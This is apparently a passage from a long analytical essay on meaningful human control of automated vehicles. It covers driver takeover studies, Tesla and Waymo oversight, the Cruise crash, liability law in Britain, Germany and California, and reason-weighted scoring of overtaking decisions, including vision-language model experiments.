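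Real cars can give much less warning than the average driver needs to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests of two cars in situations that their steering systems could not handle. One warned the driver 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both times were below the shortest average takeover time in the 520 cases. A driver who was already watching the road might have noticed the drift before the warning, in which case the warning would not have helped.

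Touching the controls may not be enough to regain control of the car. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) discusses an earlier experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but could then do nothing more to avoid a collision. Other researchers found situations in which drivers could hardly ever regain stable control, and recommended that in those situations the car stop by itself without prompting the driver to take over.

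### Sharing the wheel or trading it

The software gives no warning if it does not detect its own mistake. The Delft experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* tested how 24 drivers coped with such silent failures. The drivers were students and researchers at the university, aged 23 to 36. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back against their hands. The simulated car drove along a two-lane country road at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour, and the participants had no pedals. They had to pass nine slower vehicles by moving into the opposite lane, with five vehicles coming the other way.

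After four practice runs, each participant drove once without automation and eight times with it, four times in each of two modes:

- In haptic shared control, the driver and the software turned the wheel at the same time, so the driver could feel where the software was steering and correct it continuously.
- In traded control, only one of them steered. A light push on the wheel switched the software's steering off, and it gradually returned once the driver had stopped pushing for a second.

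In every automated run, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit him if the driver had not intervened. The experimenters had told participants that the system might make such mistakes and that they had to step in.

The experimenters recorded how soon drivers responded to the failure and the shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist. They also measured how hard drivers turned the wheel, how much the driver and the software pushed against each other, and how often drivers took over. They tracked the smoothness of the ride, the number of steering corrections, the time spent in the opposite lane and the car's distance from the software's planned path. After each automated run, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Four were about whether they had sufficient control, whether the car understood their intentions, whether they understood the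 car, and whether the two were working towards the same goal. The other three were about responsibility, safety and trust. Most of the statements were based on the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had proposed, except for the moral operational design domain, which was the same in both modes.

Drivers coped better with shared control than with traded control. They reacted 1.33 standard deviations sooner, took over more often and needed less force. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how the experimenters measured it. They recorded when the driver's force began to oppose the software's with shared control, but when the driver gained authority over the steering with traded control. However, drivers also kept a time to collision that was 0.35 standard deviations longer with shared control, and the experimenters measured this the same way in both modes.

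The experimenters expected people who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but later reactions went with higher ratings for control. They suggest that people who feel in control become complacent and react late. That does not fit the comparison between modes, because drivers gave shared control higher ratings and also reacted faster with it. The experimenters also suggest that people who react late have to make bigger corrections, which feel more like being in control than small ones do.

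The experimenters had predicted fifteen links between behaviour and ratings, and the data confirmed one. Drivers felt less understood by the car when they and the software pushed against each other more. An exploratory search found a few more links to the sense of control. Drivers felt less in control when the car strayed further from its planned path. With shared control, they felt more in control when they spent longer in the opposite lane and, surprisingly, when they had struggled more with the software. The experimenters did not correct for the number of links they examined, so some of these may be due to chance.

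The car followed a recorded path and did not adapt to the driver's intentions, so a high rating for being understood mostly meant that the wheel had not resisted much. A manufacturer could probably get better ratings by adjusting the force on the steering wheel, without making the car respond to any more of the driver's reasons. Tracking, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, depends on how the car would behave if people's reasons were different, which a questionnaire given to the driver cannot establish.

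Participants also rated shared control better for understanding the car, cooperation, safety and trust, although these comparisons too were exploratory. Their ratings for responsibility were high in both modes and did not clearly differ. They had learned beforehand that stepping in was their job, and this seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible, regardless of how well the system let them do it.

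People in a simulator know that nobody will get hurt, so they may take more risks than they would on a road. A more serious limitation for the control problem is that these participants drove for about fourteen minutes and met a failure in every automated run, whereas complacency grows over months in which the car hardly ever fails. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how alert people handle an unreliable system than of how people behave once a reliable system has left them bored.

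### What Tesla drivers reported

People who use such a car every day can describe the boredom. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed interviews with 99 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, a level 2 system that also works on city streets. They searched the transcripts for places where a driver mentioned a manoeuvre together with safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted, which they took as a sign that it was tracking the driver's reasons. Added up over accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane, the numbers of remarks were:

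| How the driver felt | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting | 22 | 2 |
| Distrustful | 1 | 9 |

Drivers who felt unsafe always described a car that had not done what they wanted. In another 13 remarks, drivers felt safe even though the car had not done what they wanted. One kept a foot on the accelerator so that he could override sudden braking, which is a fair reason to feel safe if he is quick enough. Another had often seen the car move into a lane that looked slower but turned out to be faster, and had concluded that this could not be coincidence. In such cases the car arguably tracked the driver's more distal reason, to get ahead, while going against his proximal one. But a driver who learns that the car's choice is usually right when it differs from his own also has less and less reason to step in.

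In the Delft doctoral thesis *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) returned to the full set of 103 interviews to examine tracing. Drivers generally knew they had to stay alert and keep their hands on the wheel, but they did so more when the drive seemed riskier. When using the Beta software in city traffic, they said they were ready to take over at any moment. When using ordinary Autopilot on a motorway, they looked at the scenery or read roadside signs. Some rested a hand on the wheel mainly so that its weight would trigger the sensor.

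All 19 drivers who talked about responsibility accepted that it was theirs. One expected to lose in court if he blamed Autopilot. Suryana concludes that Tesla's systems do not fully meet the conditions for meaningful human control, because a formal duty does not keep people vigilant. The interviews are limited because the participants were volunteers recruited online who described their own driving. They may have wanted to sound careful, which would make their admissions of inattention more convincing than their claims of readiness.

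According to one of the propositions that accompany the thesis, the only way to keep an operator feeling responsible is to ensure that she continuously perceives the situation as potentially hazardous. Some evidence supports this. Suryana reports that the Tesla users felt less responsible and less ready to intervene during routine, low-risk driving, and a few participants in the simulator said they felt less responsible on straight, quiet roads. But "the only way" is too strong, because interviews and one small simulator study cannot rule out every other way. A driver can also know that he is responsible and still not act on it, as happened with George McGee in Key Largo.

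If the proposition is even roughly right, carmakers have a problem, because few people would buy a car that kept them feeling in danger.

### Measuring the human's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much a supervisor contributes to an outcome, which interviews and ratings don't show. They ask how well someone could predict the outcome from the machine's part alone. If the prediction would always be right, the supervisor made no independent contribution.

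The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an action Z can turn out in several ways, each with probability p(z), its entropy in bits is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0, and one that is as likely as not has an entropy of 1 bit. The human's share of causal responsibility is then

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Y stands for everything the machine has sensed, worked out and recommended, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once Y is known. A share of 1 means that the action did not depend on the machine at all. A share of 0 means that the machine's output settled it.

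Suppose that a risk officer at a trading firm reviews 100 unusual orders and decides which to cancel. An alarm marks 50 of them as probable errors. The alarm is accurate and she knows it, so she cancels 49 of the 50 marked orders and only one of the others. She cancels half of all the orders, which makes H(Z) exactly 1 bit. But anyone who knows whether the alarm marked an order can predict her decision with 98% accuracy, so the remaining uncertainty is

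H(Z | Y) = −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits

Her share is about 14%, although she made every decision and could have overruled the alarm each time. With a worse alarm, she might cancel 40 of the marked orders and 10 of the others, and her share would rise to 72%.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to an operator who must tell targets from harmless objects with the help of an automated weapon. They assumed that she is rational and knows how good the machine is. In their main example, her share drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling the two apart, and it is close to zero when the machine is three times as good. In the model, her share is the same whether she has to approve each attack or can only stop it. Her share rises if she weighs the outcomes very differently from the machine's designers, for instance because she considers killing a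 civilian far worse than they do. She then has a reason to depart from the machine's advice even when it is better than she is at identifying targets.

They offer the measure as a test of meaningful human control, assuming that such control requires the human to have some causal responsibility. It is a persuasive warning about human approval, but a high share of responsibility is not always a good sign. An officer who ignored the alarm and tossed a coin for each order would score 100%, because her decisions would be independent of it. An excellent officer with an excellent alarm would score close to zero, even if she would have cancelled the same orders without it. The formula measures how far an officer's decisions depart from what the machine's output would predict, not whether she has good reasons for departing from it. It also averages over many cases, so a court could not use it to determine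 how far one driver caused one crash. The model also leaves out time, which is what a supervising driver most often lacks.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments that tested the model. Participants sorted ambiguous items into two categories with the help of systems of varying quality. For each condition, Douer and Meyer compared the share of responsibility that the model predicted for participants, the share measured from their choices, and their own ratings of how much they had contributed. The predictions correlated strongly with both the measured share and the ratings, so participants could apparently tell when they had little influence on the results.

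There was one systematic exception. Participants who were poor at the task but had a much better system relied on it too little, and so took on a larger causal share than they should have under the model. This is nearly the opposite of complacency. It also means that a firm could increase its staff's causal share but get worse decisions by letting them overrule a program that performs better than they do.

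These results are compatible with those from Delft, where drivers felt highly responsible in both modes, because the experiments asked different questions. Douer and Meyer asked people how much they had contributed, while the Delft experimenters asked drivers whether they felt responsible for the driving task, which sounds more like a question about duty. A supervisor can believe she contributed little and still feel responsible, which is uncomfortable when something goes wrong.

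### Whom observers blame

Suryana cites experiments by Awad and colleagues (2020) and Beckers and colleagues (2022) as evidence that people hold drivers of partly automated cars disproportionately accountable for collisions, even when the system's limits left the drivers little chance to respond. The experimenters at Delft also take Beckers and colleagues to show that observers blame drivers for crashes the drivers could not prevent. One would expect this from Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone.

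Such findings describe how people assign blame, but cannot show how much blame a driver deserves. Observers may not know how hours of uneventful supervision affect a person's attention. The Key Largo jurors, who assigned a third of the fault to Tesla, had heard expert witnesses argue about how drivers come to depend on their cars.

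## Driverless taxis and the laws that assign responsibility for them

A driverless taxi has no driver to blame. Engineers settle most questions about how it drives long before a trip begins. During the trip, a worker in an office hundreds of miles away may answer one or two more. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs level 4 taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas and has described this remote work in some detail.

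### What Waymo's remote staff do

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches a building site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car sends a question to a remote worker, who confirms which lane the cones close. The worker sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. The worker can also tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.

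In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo described the narrow role of the staff who assist its driverless taxis. They wait in a pool for requests from the cars rather than watching them for problems, and each request goes to someone trained to handle it. They cannot steer or drive the car, and its software can reject their advice. For example, if a worker proposes a path that a cyclist is about to enter, the car waits. Replies take seconds, which is too slow to prevent a collision, so Waymo leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car. In most cases the software resolves the problem before anyone replies.

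Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. It lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 they had used it only in training. When a police officer in Austin needed a Waymo out of the way during a shooting, he had to get in and drive it himself. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that he needed nearly a minute, with help from Waymo's staff, to switch off the software and move the car to a parking garage.

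Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. Its *Advice, not control*, a short public account from that month, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish. With about one worker for every 43 cars, nobody could follow each trip that way. Other companies work in a similar way. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Markey that a lorry should still be able to pull safely off the freeway if nobody answers its request.

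It is hard to judge how much of the reasoning people still do. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies that the senator wrote to refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars. Waymo calls the number a trade secret and considers it uninformative because so many requests resolve themselves. That is a fair objection to counting requests, since some are only about whether the car is clean. But Markey had also asked what share of requests led a person to change the car's plan, and Waymo did not disclose that either.

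### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to wait. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered no. The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it released the report in March.

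The car was right to stop, and it drove on because of human advice. Every company had assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office thinks this incident casts doubt on that claim, and it does, though more for some kinds of advice than for others. A car can check a proposed path against its own sensors and wait for a cyclist to pass. But when it sends a question because its sensors have left it unsure, it has much less to check the answer against.

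Markey's office also asks whether the worker had an American driving licence, because half of Waymo's remote staff are in the Philippines, where the company does not require one. This worker was in Michigan, so a foreign licence is a less likely explanation.

The safety researcher Phil Koopman thinks that such workers are really drivers. His *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* suggests that a car arguably drops to level 2 for some tens of seconds while it waits for help, and then returns to level 4. That stretches the definition of level 2, because the worker in Michigan had no brake to press when the car moved off. But the phrase "advice, not control", though accurate about the steering, is misleading about the decision, because the worker's answer decided whether the car would pass the bus. For tracking, this matters more than who turned the wheel.

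The worker contributed a fact. Texas law and Waymo's software were already based on the reason to stop, which is that children may run into the road, but the system could respond to that reason only if somebody recognised the flashing lights. A human driver at the scene would not necessarily have done better. Five other vehicles, all ordinary passenger cars, passed the bus during the same stop.

### The Cruise crash

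On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked hard but ran her over and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at around 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, since a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which Cruise's cars were supposed to move out of the way. One camera had the woman's lower legs in view the whole time, but the software did not classify or track them. Exponent also thought an attentive human driver would have realised the car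 had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out more.

A driver in that position who had just seen a person in front of the bonnet and could no longer see her would have reason enough to keep the car still and get out, even without knowing that the woman was underneath. Cruise's software lost track of the woman and proceeded as if she had gone. The first failure was in world-tracking, as it had been with Uber's software in Tempe, but the engineers had also not designed the car to stay still when it lost track of a person.

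A later collision looks better in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms. A Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child, braked and stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, a remote worker then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries and had already walked to the side of the road. So a person decided when to clear the lane, and the slowness of remote assistance did no harm.

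### Barred from the freeway

On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo on Highway 280 appeared to try to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November.

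The DMV's main concern was that the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a spokesperson who called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" for this reason. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) reports Waymo's reply that the incidents near the construction site caused no collisions or injuries. The company nevertheless stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that the ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year.

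The patrol cars are the more interesting case for tracking. Officers hold traffic back when there is something ahead that the drivers behind them cannot see, such as debris or a crash. Software that treats the patrol cars as slow traffic will pass them when there is room, a rule that works nearly every time with other slow vehicles. A human driver may not know what the officers are doing, but she stays behind them because she assumes they have a reason.

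Three cars entered the same closure, which is also significant because cars that run the same software tend to share its errors, whereas people who drive into roadworks by mistake do so independently. A correction can reach the whole fleet as fast as an error, but the measures taken after the incidents in May evidently weren't enough.

Officials exercised human control by imposing the ban. They could not have stopped any of the three cars on 5 November, but they had time to weigh the danger to road workers against the convenience of faster trips before changing where the cars may go. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would call this a change to the moral operational design domain.

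### What a better average settles

Waymo has a good deal of evidence for its reply about injuries. Its published comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes in which anyone was hurt, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death, than human drivers were estimated to have over the same distance in the same areas. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

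| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 |
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 |

Independent researchers have reached a similar result with older data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers discarded duplicate reports and scrapes too small for an ordinary driver to report. They found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. The second figure varied from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo is the only company that discloses its driverless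 mileage, so nobody can calculate such rates for its competitors.

These results are evidence about control as well as safety. Nearly everyone on the road wants to get home unhurt, and in the cities where Waymo operates, its cars serve that goal much better than the average driver does. An account of human control that gave this no weight would be implausible. The results also strengthen the case for the exception Baum and colleagues were willing to make for driverless cars.

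The crash figures do not fully address the DMV's concerns, however. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% figure cannot show that its cars are safer than human drivers there. The crash figures also omit cases where a car drives past a school bus or into a construction zone without hitting anything.

An average also weights situations by how often they occur. A rule about pulling over could be right after thousands of minor collisions and terrible after one, and that one case would barely change the rate. Tracking depends on what the car would do in that one case, which is comparable to the husky in the snow. A passenger can use the average to judge how likely she is to get hurt, which may be all she wants to know, but the woman under the Cruise car could reasonably ask for more than a good average.

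The human benchmark that the cars are compared with includes drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo has simulated how an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard would respond in traffic conflicts, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo also says the comparison is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

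### Three ways to find someone answerable

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Such drivers are sober and attentive, so a fleet could be much safer than the average driver and still fall short of this standard.

The Act divides a driver's responsibilities among several parties. Each self-driving car must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or the software's developer, which answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The regulator can fine this company, order it to make changes or withdraw its authorisation. A person who sits in the car and could drive it is the user-in-charge. While the car is driving itself, she is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or running a red light, whereas a supervising driver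 remains liable for them. She must still make sure the car is insured and take over if it gives her proper warning. On trips without a user-in-charge, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle and deal with problems.

Most of this scheme has not yet been implemented. The government plans to issue permits for pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and to implement the scheme fully in the second half of 2027.

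Germany has had a law on driverless vehicles since July 2021. It requires a human technical supervisor who can switch the vehicle off or approve manoeuvres remotely, but who need not watch the vehicle constantly. If a fallen tree blocks the lane and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line, the car must enter a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. If the supervisor suggests a different manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must not carry it out.

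This arrangement addresses a worry that some founders of the tracking account have raised. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, accept that it can be right to break a traffic rule, for instance to avoid a collision or let an ambulance through, but doubt that cars will soon have the moral sensitivity to judge when. A human driver who breaks a rule may have to justify herself to a judge, and it is debatable whether anything comparable could work for a machine. Mecacci and colleagues also object to engineers deciding which laws a car may routinely break, because elected legislators made those laws. In Germany, legislators have set the procedure, and a particular person can explain why she approved the manoeuvre.

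The procedure works only if the car can safely stop and wait, and its software detects when a question is needed. Cruise's car would probably not have sent a question, because pulling over after a collision breaks no rule.

Traffic tickets in California are issued to drivers, so when police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could not issue one. Under a state law that took effect on 1 July 2026, an officer can instead issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must report it to the DMV. The notice carries no fine, but it gives the DMV a record of violations to consider when deciding whether to restrict a company's permit. The law also requires companies to run a telephone line for emergency services and to keep their cars out of an area when officials tell them to.

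### Does paying count as answering?

All three laws require someone to respond when a driverless car does something wrong. The tracing condition also requires a person who understands the system and knows that others may hold her to account for it. Calvert and colleagues accept that this could be a designer or an employee in a control centre. A company can pay compensation without having any such person on its staff. In Britain, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Germany makes the vehicle's keeper liable whether or not he did anything wrong. These rules serve injured people well because compensation doesn't depend on finding out who understood the system.

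Calvert and colleagues describe several kinds of responsibility gap, and paying compensation closes few of them. Besides the gap in blame that Matthias described, a moral accountability gap arises if people become less able to understand their own conduct and explain it to one another. A company that settles every claim but never learns why its car pulled over leaves both gaps open.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly on safety grounds and partly because, according to the DMV, Cruise had withheld footage of the dragging. Federal regulators later fined the company $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. In a criminal case, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. Both financial penalties were for what people at Cruise told the authorities, not for the rule that made the car pull over.

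That is understandable, since it is easier to prove what a company knew when it wrote a report than what anyone knew when they programmed a response to collisions. British legislators used this in the 2024 Act, which makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify safety information, and a more serious one if someone dies or is badly hurt. The individual the company has nominated to answer for that information can also be guilty. This probably does more for tracing than a large fine on the company would, because it gives one identifiable person a strong motive, even before any crash, to find out what the cars do.

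Germany's technical supervisor is even easier to identify, and so easier to blame for other people's decisions. If the worker in Michigan had been a technical supervisor in Germany, he or she would have been the obvious person to blame for the wrong answer about the school bus, even though other people had worded the question, chosen what the screen would show and decided how many cars each worker would serve. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone applies to people who supervise cars from an office as well as to drivers. A law can guard against such misplaced blame by giving duties to the people who design the supervisor's job, as Britain does to some extent by licensing operators.

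The DMV's condition for lifting the freeway ban may come closest to what tracing requires, although it assigns no blame. To meet it, someone at Waymo has to work out why the cars entered the construction zones and convince officials that the cars will not do it again. Waymo could then hardly claim that nobody there was in a position to understand the risk.

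## Overtaking a cyclist as a test of reason-responsive cars

In Germany, a driverless car that can pass a fallen tree only by crossing a solid line must first get approval from its technical supervisor. Slow cyclists are far more common than fallen trees, so requiring approval to pass each one would take a great many supervisors. Researchers at Delft have therefore tried to build the relevant reasons into the car.

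The example comes from a video of a Tesla using Full Self-Driving Beta. The car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow two-way road where a double yellow line forbids overtaking. Although the opposite lane is empty, the software stays behind the cyclist, while a human driver overtakes illegally. The passenger would like to arrive on time, and the lawmaker wants everyone to stay in lane. The cyclist wants plenty of room but may also dislike having a car close behind for long.

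### What eighteen experts said

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed eighteen specialists in automated driving for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. Nearly all were from the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. Twelve worked in research and six in industry, in fields ranging from motion planning to ethics and law. The specialists first described what a car should consider when planning any manoeuvre, and the researchers sorted their answers into thirteen kinds of reason, including safety, obeying the law, efficiency, comfort, fairness, emissions and local driving customs.

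The experts then watched the video. In the accompanying description, the passenger had an important meeting and the cyclist was riding at half the car's speed. Those who predicted that the car would stay behind mostly cited the law and safety. Five experts described the human driver taking control to overtake, which would make the offence the driver's.

Although asked for predictions, some experts also said what the car ought to do. Six thought it should overtake, arguing that a car following closely puts stress on the cyclist and holds up other traffic, which can itself be dangerous. Only one expert, the sole legal specialist, said it should stay behind. Experts on both sides cited safety, with one wanting to avoid a risky manoeuvre and another wanting to avoid disrupting traffic. An expert in Britain saw less of a conflict, because drivers there may legally overtake a cyclist riding below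 10 miles an hour.

In his thesis, Suryana also reports how the experts ranked the three people's intentions. Twelve put the cyclist first, five the lawmaker and none the passenger. The remaining expert refused to rank them, on the ground that legal and safety obligations should decide the matter and not preferences. Suryana derives three guidelines from the interviews:

- The safety of the most vulnerable road users comes first.
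- The car obeys the law by default and departs from it only if everyone stays safe.
- Any departure must serve the public good and not just the convenience of the people in the car.

### A trigger for overtaking

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) turns the reasons of the driver, the cyclist and the lawmaker into scores between 0 and 1, which the software updates throughout the drive. The driver's score starts to fall once the car has spent ten seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. The cyclist's score falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if it stays there for more than five seconds. The lawmaker's score falls when the car crosses the centre line. If any score drops below 0.7, the car looks for a new path, and the planning software can reduce the penalty for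 using the forbidden lane.

In a simulation without this supervision, the car followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds. With it, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The car crossed the line, overtook and finished in 18 seconds.

The driver's impatience triggered the overtaking, which fits badly with the guideline about the public good. The driver's score would have triggered it even if the cyclist had not minded being followed closely. One could still defend the manoeuvre for the cyclist's sake, since nobody was following her closely afterwards.

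### Scoring the possible paths

Once the car starts looking for a new path, it needs a way to choose one. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, score each possible path T with the formula

S(T) = B(w) · Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_b αᵢ_b Fᵢ_b(T)

where i stands for a person and b for one of that person's reasons. F measures how well the path serves the reason, from 0 to 1, averaged over the whole path. The α weights show how much each reason matters to the person who has it, and the w weights show how much each person counts. If everybody has a single reason, the formula becomes

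S(T) = B(w) · (w_P F_P + w_C F_C + w_L F_L)

for the passenger, the cyclist and the lawmaker. The three weights add up to 1.

B(w) is a balance function, meant to discourage designers from leaving anyone out. For three people who should ideally count equally, it is

B(w) = [1 − √(⅓ Σ(wᵢ − ⅓)²) / √(Σ(⅓)²)] · min(3wᵢ)

This equals 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when any of them is 0. But B depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same number. For any fixed, nonzero weights, B can't change which path ranks first.

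The researchers compared four paths past a cyclist riding at 5 kilometres an hour: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving the cyclist much more weight favoured the large gap, and giving the lawmaker much more weight favoured staying behind. Near the boundaries between choices, a slight change in the weights changed which path scored highest.

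It is strange that the path with the small gap scores best, since Suryana and colleagues themselves describe it as showing limited concern for the cyclist. Averaging probably explains part of it. A car passes a bicycle in a few seconds, so even a frightening pass hardly lowers a score averaged over the whole path. The distance scale also separates close passes from wider ones much less than any cyclist would. With the 8-metre threshold from the earlier simulation, the cyclist's safety score at d metres is e^(−0.2(8 − d)), which gives 0.22 for a gap of half a metre and 0.27 for a gap of a metre and a half.

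The lawmaker's score is similarly lenient. A car that is a metre over the line still gets 0.82, although a police officer would probably consider only whether it had crossed the line. The researchers acknowledge this problem.

### Who is entitled to set the weights?

Suppose there are only two paths, with the following invented scores. The fifth column weights the passenger, the cyclist and the lawmaker equally. The last weights the lawmaker at 0.5 and the other two at 0.25 each.

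| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Lawmaker | Total, equal weights | Total, lawmaker at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake with a wide gap | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Stay behind | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The car overtakes when all three weights are equal and stays behind when the lawmaker counts for half. The totals leave out the balance function, which would multiply both figures in the last column by about 0.6. If the passenger and the cyclist always share the remaining weight equally, the decision changes when the lawmaker's weight reaches about 0.41, so the car breaks the law at 0.40 but not at 0.42. It is hard to imagine a moral argument for choosing one of these weights over the other, yet every car with the same software would use whichever was chosen.

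A passenger who set the weights in her own car would be setting them for the cyclist too. The manufacturer has a commercial reason to favour the passenger, who is its customer. The experts' knowledge of automated driving gives them no special authority on how much a stranger's meeting matters. They also treated safety as non-negotiable, which a weighted sum can't express, because in such a sum a large enough saving in time can always make up for a loss of safety.

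Legislators have the best claim, but the formula misrepresents their role. A legislature that bans overtaking on a stretch of road has presumably already considered what drivers and cyclists want. The formula counts those interests again and weighs the legislature's conclusion against them as if it were a third party's interest.

Legislators could instead write an exception into the law, like the British rule about slow cyclists. The cyclist in these simulations would be slow enough to qualify, so the car could overtake legally without weighing the lawmaker's reasons against anyone else's. No legislature can foresee every case that needs an exception, but it could foresee this one, because cars get stuck behind bicycles every day.

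Where there is no exception, a regulator could at least approve the weights. Suryana and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the scores to examine a car's planned behaviour without access to the company's source code. They could also work backwards from a car's choices to the weights that would explain them. This is an advantage even if Kozlovski is right that sometimes no option is best.

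### Giving the reasons to a language model

A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, can be given reasons in ordinary words. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reasons change the model's decisions. It used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 because the newer GPT-5.2 was too expensive and hard to access. Each model received a simulated view of the road and a description of the situation, and had to choose between overtaking a cyclist and staying behind. The cyclist was ten metres ahead, riding at 13 kilometres an hour, and the car had been following for 24 seconds.

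Some prompts also included all thirteen kinds of reason from the interviews, written as a policy. Avoiding physical harm always came first, and the model had to weigh the other reasons against one another. Each prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, an instruction to compare the two options, or neither. The experimenters ran each combination thirty times.

No model overtook the cyclist without being given the reasons. When given them, the largest model overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when also prompted to reason step by step or compare the options. The smallest model never overtook more than 11 times.

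The experimenters treated overtaking as the correct answer because, they say, a clear majority of experts had recommended it. That is true only of the experts who gave a recommendation. The interview results list six of the eighteen experts as favouring overtaking.

The experimenters then told the largest model to compare the options, and varied the scene and the permitted length of its explanation. The table shows how many times it overtook in thirty runs.

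| Scene | A few sentences | Any length |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 29 | 23 |
| Another car approaching | 0 | 28 |
| Another car behind, none approaching | 1 | 12 |

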